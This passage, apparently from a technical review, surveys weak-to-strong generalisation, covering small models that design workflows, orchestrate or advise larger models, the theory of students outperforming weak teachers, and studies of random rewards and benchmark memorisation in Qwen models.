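$$\sum_t e^{r_t/\tau}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,s_t)$$

where π_θ is the small model and τ is 0.4. This is supervised fine-tuning in which better workflows count for more. A workflow with a reward of 1 has a weight of e^2.5, or about 12, compared with 3.5 for a reward of 0.5 and 1 for a reward of 0. (The formula printed in the paper adds the weight instead of multiplying by it. That would make the rewards irrelevant, so it is presumably a misprint.)

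Training on five benchmarks took about half an hour on two GPUs, plus $10 to $20 per benchmark for the strong model's answers.

### What the workflows added

GPT-4o-mini was the strong model in the main experiment. The table compares workflows by the small model with plain step-by-step prompting and with AFlow, an earlier method in which GPT-4o designs the workflow from ready-made parts. Scores are in per cent, and the small model had not trained on the last two benchmarks:

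| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompt | AFlow, designed by GPT-4o | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.5 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 56.6 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| MBPP (code) | 72.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| GSM Hard (arithmetic) | 39.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH, hardest level | 56.9 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.7 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
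| HumanEval (code) | 88.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.4 |

The untrained small model already beat AFlow on six of the seven benchmarks. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the freedom to write any code and the feedback after each round. Training improved the score on every benchmark, but by more than seven points only on GSM Hard. Fine-tuning on the same data without the reward weights gave 57.2% on GSM Hard, so learning which workflows had scored well was essential there.

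GSM Hard is a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. The small model's workflow prompts the strong model for five Python programs, runs them and takes the most common result, so the computer does the arithmetic. When Nie and colleagues gave the workflows designed for GPT-4o-mini to stronger models, GPT-4o's score on GSM Hard rose from 55.0% to 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 53.8% to 78.2%. These scores are hardly above GPT-4o-mini's 76.6%, which suggests that arithmetic had been the main obstacle for all three. On MBPP, the same transfer raised GPT-4o from 75.9% to 90.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 77.7% to 89.8%.

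The MBPP workflow also runs candidate programs against some of each problem's public tests, so even on test questions the strong model gets verified information that a plain prompt doesn't provide.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the strong model, a small model trained on two other sets of school problems reached 86.5% on GSM8K, compared with 76.8% for AFlow. Its lead over AFlow ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 points. The paper's abstract describes this as the lead over the strongest automated baseline, but on SVAMP, another set of school problems, a different automated method called ADAS came within 1.4 points. Nie and colleagues do not report how well the small model solves any of these problems by itself, so we cannot calculate a PGR, which needs that score as its weak floor.

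### Small models in charge of a team

An orchestrator makes new decisions for each question, often choosing among several large models. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, for this role. For up to 50 turns, it reasons about the problem, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools include web search, a Python interpreter and other language models such as GPT-5. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reaching correct outcomes, keeping cost low, working quickly and following the user's preferences about tools, but gave no reward to attempts that failed the task.

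The tests were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many subjects; FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several sources; and τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. Scores are in per cent, and the cost is in US cents per question on the first two:

| Model in charge | Can call other models? | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
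| Qwen3-8B, untrained | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |

Access to larger models raised the untrained orchestrator's HLE score by 26 points, mostly because it passed work to GPT-5. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. The gain over GPT-5 working alone is only two to three points, so the saving is the more impressive result. When Su and colleagues replaced the large models, including GPT-5, with ones the orchestrator had not seen in training, its HLE score fell to 22.0%. That was still higher than any other model achieved when directing the same replacements, but the drop shows that the result depends heavily on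 the models that do the work.

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a plan at once. The plan has up to five steps, and each step names a large model, gives it an instruction and lists the earlier results it may read. Training used 960 problems with known answers. The resulting system scored 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 84.8% for the best single model in its team, and 83.9% on LiveCodeBench, against 82.9%.

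A 3-billion-parameter version learned to pick the same large models as the 7-billion-parameter one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the 7-billion-parameter version's better instructions. A director can therefore be much weaker than the models it directs, but its own ability still affects how well the team performs.

*FlowSteer* (2026) and *E³-Orch* (2026) also train only the model that plans and leave the models that carry out the plan unchanged.

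### Small models that give advice

An advisor has less control, because the large model can ignore it. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a small open model is trained by reinforcement learning to write advice for each input. The large model receives the advice in its prompt, and the advisor's reward depends on the large model's answer. The researchers trained advisors with cheap large models and then used them with more capable ones.

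With advice from a small model, GPT-5.2's accuracy on a tax-calculation task rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, or about five more correct answers on a test of only 25 problems. GPT-5.2 made a first attempt before receiving the advice. A second attempt probably doesn't explain the gain, because in the same set-up an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, while a trained one raised it to 76.8%.

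In a programming task, advice reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, without lowering its success rate. The abstract gives Gemini 3 Pro's reduction as 24.6%, but that figure is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training.

A task with hidden preferences shows most clearly what the advisor contributes. The large model had to write reviews for named people, one of whom wanted ten words and another a thousand, but the prompt did not mention these preferences. The advisor learned them from the rewards and passed them on. Advice helps less when the large model already knows what it needs. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, advice made no significant difference even to GPT-4o mini.

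*Beyond the Model* (2026) found a similar tendency in programming agents. More elaborate arrangements of prompts and tools could help weaker models a great deal, but the benefit tended to shrink, unevenly, as the models improved.

Advice can still help a strong commercial system. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter advisor to raise a financial research agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6% on 220 expert-written questions. The agent's own high-effort setting reached 56.0% and cost 59% more per question. The advisor learned from 1,819 graded questions. Another language model, which could see the grades and the agent's attempts, wrote much of the advice that the advisor learned to imitate, so the advisor was partly passing on that model's analysis.

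### Would a strong model direct itself as well?

Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AdviSD*, provide the closest comparison. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 different advisors on BFCL-v3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. Average accuracy is in per cent:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
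| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| The strong model itself, without task training | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on rewards | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

Without training, the strong model was a better advisor than the small one. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the small advisor did better for Gemini but not for Claude. AdviSD also trains the advisor on corrections to its earlier advice, concentrating on the points where that advice had noticeably changed the probability the advisor assigned to the strong model's response. Choosing the same number of corrections at random lowered scores by 2.5 to 4.9 points.

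Other studies also compare a trained small model with an untrained strong one. Nie and colleagues found that their trained model designed better workflows for two sets of school problems than GPT-4o did in the same set-up, although GPT-4o was designing for a weaker model rather than for itself. They also found that ADAS, which shows GPT-4o its earlier designs and their scores, did no better over 30 rounds than 30 independent designs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) also reports that adding past designs to the prompt worked less well than producing designs in parallel. GPT-5 did poorly as an orchestrator because it sent most of its work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

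None of these studies trained a strong model to direct itself using the same scores, but Asawa and colleagues did train a larger model directly on the task. A 3-billion-parameter advisor raised a 7-billion-parameter model's Kalamang translation score from 31.2 to 39.0, while reinforcement learning on the larger model raised it to 42.4. The advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training. Direct training looks like the better choice for a developer who can change the strong model's weights.

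### What is left without graded answers?

The workflow method needs labelled problems for every new task. Even on the "unseen" benchmarks, the small model received ten rounds of scores and corrected errors from a validation set, which had 60 problems for GPQA and 33 for HumanEval. *AutoSynth* (2025) describes this dependence as a limitation of all existing methods that optimise workflows. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) proposes a method that needs no labels.

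A workflow built for one task can sometimes work on a related one. Nie and colleagues used the best workflow for MBPP unchanged on HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 87.7% to 96.4%. A workflow from MMLU Pro raised the model's GPQA score from 39.1% to 44.4%. Writing several programs and testing them is useful for most short coding problems, so a developer may need labels for only one task of each kind.

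Orchestrators and advisors need grades only during training. Su and colleagues generated many of their training tasks automatically, with solutions, and used GPT-5 to judge answers. The AdviSD advisors trained on BFCL-v3 also helped on four other benchmarks without further training, raising the average score from 74.5% to 77.2% for Gemini and from 70.4% to 74.0% for Claude.

The small model would have to rely on its own judgement if there were no graded answers at any stage. Untrained advisors lowered the strong model's average score on both of Agrawal and colleagues' main benchmarks, whether that model was Gemini or Claude. The untrained orchestrator did much better, but largely by passing the problem to GPT-5.

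## Why can a student do better than the model that taught it?

A student can beat its teacher if it fails to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, even though training rewards it for copying them. This happens when the mistakes are too irregular to learn, or when copying them would make the student wrong on similar cases that the teacher got right. Researchers have proved versions of both ideas, but mostly for models that output a number or choose from a short list of labels.

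A 2025 forum post on weak-to-strong generalisation compares weak supervision to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns much as they would from a corrected copy. But if the same wrong formula appeared in every chapter, the student would learn it.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose a weak teacher attempts a problem many times and is right 40% of the time. Its other attempts are spread over six wrong answers, with 10% each. A student that learns these proportions and samples its answers from them will also be right 40% of the time. But if it always gives the most likely answer, it will always be right on this problem.

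Now suppose the teacher is still right 40% of the time but makes the same mistake, such as overlooking the word "twice", 45% of the time. The wrong answer this mistake produces is now the most likely one, so the student will always be wrong. More data from this teacher would only make the student more confident in that answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse this effect through temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely output. They prove that a student that perfectly matches a mixture of teachers can't beat the best of them if it samples without lowering the temperature, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the student nearly always gives its most likely output, so it beats every teacher if those outputs score higher than the best teacher does.

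A student can do better than a single teacher whose errors are random, or better than several teachers with different strengths. For example, three teachers might specialise in algebra, geometry and counting. Each is always right in its own subject and picks at random from ten answers in the other two, so each scores 40% on an equal mix of questions. On an algebra question, the correct answer receives (100 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 40% of the teachers' combined probability, and each wrong answer receives less than 7%. The same holds in the other subjects, so a student that gives the answer with the highest combined probability is right every time.

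Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models on written records of online chess games. The records included moves and results but no board, rules or player ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300 and a third on players up to 1,500. At sampling temperatures near zero, the first two models played at a rating of roughly 1,500, higher than any player in their training data. The third did not outperform the best players in its training data.

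Lowering the temperature helped a great deal in a few positions and only a little in most, as one would expect if weak players usually play sensibly but blunder at different moments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. Consistent with this, moves in common positions were less varied in the data that included stronger players. The researchers say their models removed errors and that the experiment gives no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

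The chess data came from a very large number of players, but most weak-to-strong experiments use one teacher, whose errors are more likely to follow a pattern.

### How disagreement can measure the gain

The student's disagreement with its teacher can show how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

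The errors are average squared differences from the correct values, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and training minimises squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the last linear layer of a pretrained model.
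- The correct function is in that set.
- The student finds the function in the set that best fits the teacher, as if it had unlimited data.

For example, suppose the correct value for each of two inputs is 3. The teacher predicts 6 for one and 2 for the other, so its mean squared error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. The student's pretrained representation treats the inputs as the same, so the student must predict the same value for both. Its best fit to the teacher is 4. The misfit between student and teacher is then (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, and the student's error is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

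If the teacher had predicted 5 for both inputs, its error would have been 4. The student could have matched those predictions exactly, with no misfit and no improvement. The student removes only the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent.

The proof is short. Write *t* for the correct function, *w* for the teacher's and *s* for the student's. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}(w-t)^2 = \mathbb{E}(s-t)^2 + \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]$$

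The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving the student slightly toward the correct function would also bring it closer to the teacher. Convexity allows that move, so *s* would not have been the best fit. Dropping the term leaves the inequality.

A second theorem allows for a student that can only approximate the correct function and learns from limited data, but it adds some error terms. In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the student's gain over its teacher was close to the misfit. The extra terms can still matter. On one molecular dataset, with all eight teachers, the student's error was higher than the predicted limit, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. With the best teacher, the student's error was 1.07 and the limit was 0.90. The student with the lowest predicted limit was still the best one.

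A student's disagreement with its teacher is a good sign only if the student has the better representation. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. It also measured lost accuracy when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one.

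*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also partly relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that goes to zero as the number of models grows.

### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct a weak teacher's errors even though they are usually not random noise. If the teacher is a fixed model or rule, it gives the same wrong label every time it sees the same input. The student can still correct that label if the teacher labelled enough similar inputs, or neighbours, correctly. A student that treats neighbours alike can't copy the mistake without also getting those neighbours wrong.

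They call the condition expansion. Within each true class, take any large enough group of correctly labelled cases that the student could get right. If the group makes up a share *p* of all the correctly labelled cases, its neighbours must include more than *c* × *p* of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the teacher's labels fairly well, the theorem says

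$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where α is the teacher's error rate in that class. When *c* is above two-thirds, the last term is negative. The full theorem adds a penalty for cases where the student gives neighbours different labels, and a further version requires it only to treat most neighbours alike.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The teacher was a simple rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model, and a review's neighbours were its paraphrases. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs:

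| True class | Teacher's error | Estimated *c* | Disagreement with teacher | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 35% |

For negative reviews, the formula gives a limit of about 9%, and a tighter version in the paper gives 5%. For positive reviews, the limit is 37%, which is above the teacher's error. The student did slightly worse than the teacher on these reviews. One experiment with two classes is little evidence, and the values of *c* are rough estimates because finding the worst-case group of reviews is impractical.

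The student's representation is essential, because a student that only counted words could copy the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes expansion to training examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can learn.

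Under both theories, there is no reason to expect a student to correct its teacher's mistakes if it is flexible enough to learn them exactly. The forum post argues that with a large enough gap between the models and enough data, the student should therefore end up imitating the teacher. The gap might have to be very large, since imitating a system exactly can take far more capacity than the system itself has, just as emulating an old games console takes a much more powerful computer. The post suggests limiting the total influence of the teacher's data, however much of it there is.

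### Errors that remain however much data there is

A student can do better than its teacher and still be wrong. In the example with two inputs, the student predicts 4 when the correct value is 3, and more labels from the same teacher would not change that.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, study this remaining error. They model a strong language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different styles of answering. The weak teacher uses the right concept but makes many errors. For instance, when the researchers asked Falcon-7B to answer questions like a pirate, one answer had the right style but gave John Wayne, instead of Paul Newman, as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*.

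Training GPT-3.5 on the teacher's pirate-style answers taught it their errors as well as their style. Somerstep and colleagues prove, for a simple regression model, that mixing a biased teacher with a strong model that has the wrong concept generally can't remove both biases. They recommend refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the teacher's answers and then writes new ones to train on. Yang and colleagues used this approach in their experiments on mathematics. After refinement, GPT-3.5 answered in pirate style and named Paul Newman.

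In a later paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show that refinement also leaves an error. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from flawed examples, and it usually still assigns some probability to other concepts. If it assigns a 10% probability to its ordinary style, about a tenth of the refined answers will be in that style, and collecting more answers won't lower that share.

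The researchers show that, under their assumptions, an idealised method could remove the error by separating the strong model's concepts and using the weak data only to choose among them. They tried a simple version with GPT-4o-mini, grouping its answers by style and training it on the group closest to the weak teacher's answers. Direct training on weak answers reduced accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the style incompletely. The grouping method did well on both accuracy and style, but the test was easy for it because the researchers had set up the strong model as a mixture of two distinct personas. They warn that the idealised method may be impractical for mathematical reasoning.

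### What pretraining contributes

All these explanations rely on the student already having a useful representation of the task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where that representation comes from. In the paper's mathematical model, the task depends on a single direction in a space with many dimensions, and the teacher knows that direction only roughly. A randomly initialised student starts almost at right angles to that direction. With 10,000 dimensions, the overlap is typically about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the hard tasks the paper considers, such a student learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, when the amount of data is proportional to the number of dimensions.

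Pretraining finds the strongest pattern in unlabelled data. If that pattern is close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels moves the student closer, until the teacher's bias stops further progress. The proof guarantees this only when the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network's activation function. In simulations, students improved from as far away as 50 degrees. Those with a good start soon outperformed the teacher, but very long training gradually brought back the teacher's errors.

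Yao and colleagues then tested language models at different stages of pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained a linear classifier on top of each version, using labels from a weak supervisor, such as a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the supervisor. Later versions did, and their accuracy rose before levelling off.

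The gain was also larger when a simple linear test could detect relevant concepts in the model's activations. This is partly expected, because the student was itself a linear classifier on those activations.

The experiments are good evidence that pretraining matters, as the elicitation account predicts, but not that it is always necessary. Yao and colleagues acknowledge theoretical settings in which students beat their teachers without it. All the language tasks were about which replies are more helpful or harmless.

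### When the two models make the same mistakes

A teacher may also know things that its student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether students gain more from teachers whose errors differ from their own. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match 82% of the time by chance. A standard correction is

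$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two models match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by using the models' full probabilities and counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

One study paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models were before training, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, and after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models, the correlation was −0.35, or about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. The remaining relationship is modest and doesn't prove that different errors cause larger gains.

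Students averaged 75.1% before training, their teachers 79.2%, and the trained students 82.5%. The same students trained on correct labels averaged 86.3%. Goel and colleagues compared the trained students with these ceiling models on individual questions:

- Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. They attribute this to elicitation.
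- Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge gained from the teacher.

The second figure probably overstates how much the student learned from the teacher. Two copies of a model trained on different labels will disagree on some questions anyway, and the student may have answered some of those questions correctly before training.

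Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that this could reduce the gains from training models on each other's labels. However, they compared models of similar ability, so the trend doesn't directly show that a strong student's errors are becoming more like those of a much weaker teacher.

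### Which results cover worked solutions?

Very little of this theory covers multi-step solutions. Charikar and colleagues prove their result for predicting numbers, while Lang and colleagues, as well as Mulgund and Pabbaraju, prove theirs for classification. Fully fine-tuning a language model also breaks the convexity assumption, although Charikar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some non-convex experiments.

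The neighbour theorem is also hard to apply here because it assumes that the teacher is right more than half the time in every class. Gemma-2b, one of the teachers in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, solved only a quarter of the school problems. The natural neighbours of a word problem are versions with different names and numbers. If the teacher overlooks "twice" in one version, it may well overlook it in the others, and the student will have no correct labels nearby to learn from. Such repeated errors could explain why students trained on every worked solution sometimes do no better than their teachers.

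Averaging comes closer, since the chess models had to choose good moves throughout a game. But the proof concerns a single choice from a fixed list, and a written solution is a long series of choices. Suppose 60% of a teacher's solutions are right, with 20% using each of three openings, while the other 40% share one flawed opening. A student that always takes the most likely opening will go wrong. Voting on final answers avoids this problem, which may be why many of the successful methods do it.

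Somerstep and colleagues' 2025 analysis includes a model of generated text, in which each concept is a process that produces tokens one at a time, but their formal result on training directly on weak outputs covers only regression. Ye and colleagues' theorem on agents' attempts applies to tasks with many steps, though it assumes that learning to rank recorded attempts makes an agent act better.

Goel and colleagues used only tasks with fixed answer options, because researchers lack a reliable way to measure how similar two pieces of free text are. It is therefore unknown whether a student learns more mathematics from a teacher whose faulty steps differ from its own.

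## How much of the gain is owed to the weak supervisor?

The weak supervisor often accounts for only part of a strong model's improvement, and many experiments can't show how large that part is. Some strong models improve a great deal even when trained with random rewards. On some tasks, a model trained on its own labels does almost as well as one trained on correct labels.

To measure the weak supervisor's share of the gain, an experimenter has to know how much the strong model would have improved without it. When Park and colleagues combined verified rewards with a weak teacher's policy shift, the student scored 15.4 points higher than with the rewards alone, which is about a third of its total gain. But a student trained with a proxy teacher and no rewards did slightly better than one trained with rewards alone, so either source could have produced most of the gain by itself. The 15.4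 points are therefore what the teacher adds for a developer who already has the rewards.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with less and less informative ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. These are its gains after 300 training steps:

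| What earned a reward | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model gave most often | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. But when the Llama and OLMo2 models were given random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, their scores stayed roughly level or fell.

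In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. The effect needs explaining because training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, so with random rewards the upward and downward pushes should cancel out.

Suppose a token's probability can change by at most 20% in either direction. A probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11% before it reaches 1, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it does block a fall below 0.72. The limit therefore weakens some downward pushes on likely tokens and no upward ones, so the model drifts toward what it already tended to do.

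Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses, and those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised that share to about 90% or more. But this habit can't fully explain the gain, because if every response had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points.

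### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably memorised much of the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one case, a general-purpose Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

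On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the problems when given the same share of the text. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, it completed none. Random rewards also improved scores much less on the newer competition. Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, while the changes from all the substitute rewards on AIME 2025 ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

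Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to rule out memorisation. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

Memorisation doesn't explain every case, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated problems, but with two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of curated, more task-focused text. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9.

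The results varied widely between runs. When both versions learned from the earlier version's responses, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

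Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can help. Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that they can do so even when the model has not memorised the test problems, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the explanations based on clipping, memorisation and model strength, and leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

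A low starting score can also make training look more useful than it is. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with its official chat format than without it, and that much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only made up for this loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official and standardised results, and argue that training should at least beat a prompt containing a few examples. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, even a prompt of meaningless filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without any training.

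### What this means for weak teachers

In Yuan and colleagues' clearest result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 71.2% on MATH after training on a weak teacher's reasoning traces. The same model reached 70.8% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiment, which trained it with random rewards. The studies used different prompts and training methods, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But because random rewards can also lead to a score of about 71%, such a score is not evidence that the student learned any mathematics from its teacher. The finding that traces with wrong answers produced most of the gain is also consistent with the gain not depending on correct supervision.

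Memorised problems are less likely to have inflated some other results. Yang and colleagues' main student was Llama2-70b, and Bansal and colleagues used Gemma 2. Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model, but their guided search more than doubled its score on AIME 2025, where memorised problems are an unlikely explanation. Comparing two ways of training the same student is also more trustworthy than comparing its scores before and after training, because memorised problems would help in both cases. Park and colleagues made such a comparison in mathematics, training their Qwen3 student with and without the teacher.

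Training with random rewards can also improve a Qwen model's score on an old benchmark, so such a gain alone can't establish what a weak teacher contributed. This doesn't mean that weak teachers contribute nothing.

### Learning from eight examples

Rahman and colleagues tested poor supervision without a weak model. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles that require step-by-step procedures, such as finding the largest island on a grid. In separate experiments, they used very few examples, rewards based partly on wrong answers, and rewards derived from the model's own output.

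The smallest training set had eight problems with correct answers. The researchers measured when each model's training reward levelled off, defined as the first step at which it reached 99% of its maximum. The table shows results for training on eight mathematics problems, with gains in points up to that step:

| Model | Step at which reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science questions |
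|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Training the Qwen models on eight problems worked about as well as training them on 2,048. The Llama models quickly learned to answer the eight training problems but improved less on new ones, and needed at least 512 examples to improve substantially. The Qwen models also needed more data for the graph puzzles, a kind of task that is probably rare in their pretraining text.

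A gain from eight examples is hard to explain as new mathematical knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points on MATH-500 even when the eight examples were graph puzzles, almost exactly the gain that random rewards produced. Some of this improvement probably comes from giving complete, readable answers. The Qwen models may have had more room to improve in this way because, unlike the Llama models, they had not already been tuned to follow instructions.

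Even eight examples carried some extra verified information, because the researchers used checked answers to select them. They had each model attempt every candidate problem 16 times and kept only the problems that it solved at least once but not every time.

### Wrong answers and self-made rewards

In the noisy-reward experiments, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the answers were wrong. The Llama models did worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did the Qwen models on graph puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many answers were wrong, which suggests the model was memorising the answers.

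A student's success with a weak teacher's flawed labels may be due as much to the student as to the teacher. In mathematics, a teacher that gets half its answers wrong might be adequate for Qwen but harmful for Llama.

When no correct answers are available, a model can supply its own reward. The researchers tried two such rewards, one favouring responses in which the model is confident and the other favouring responses that match the majority of its own answers. The confidence reward eventually caused performance to collapse in every setting. The majority reward improved only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model. On science, it helped Qwen2.5-3B at first, but performance collapsed after 500 steps as the model converged on a single response, which guarantees that its answers all agree.

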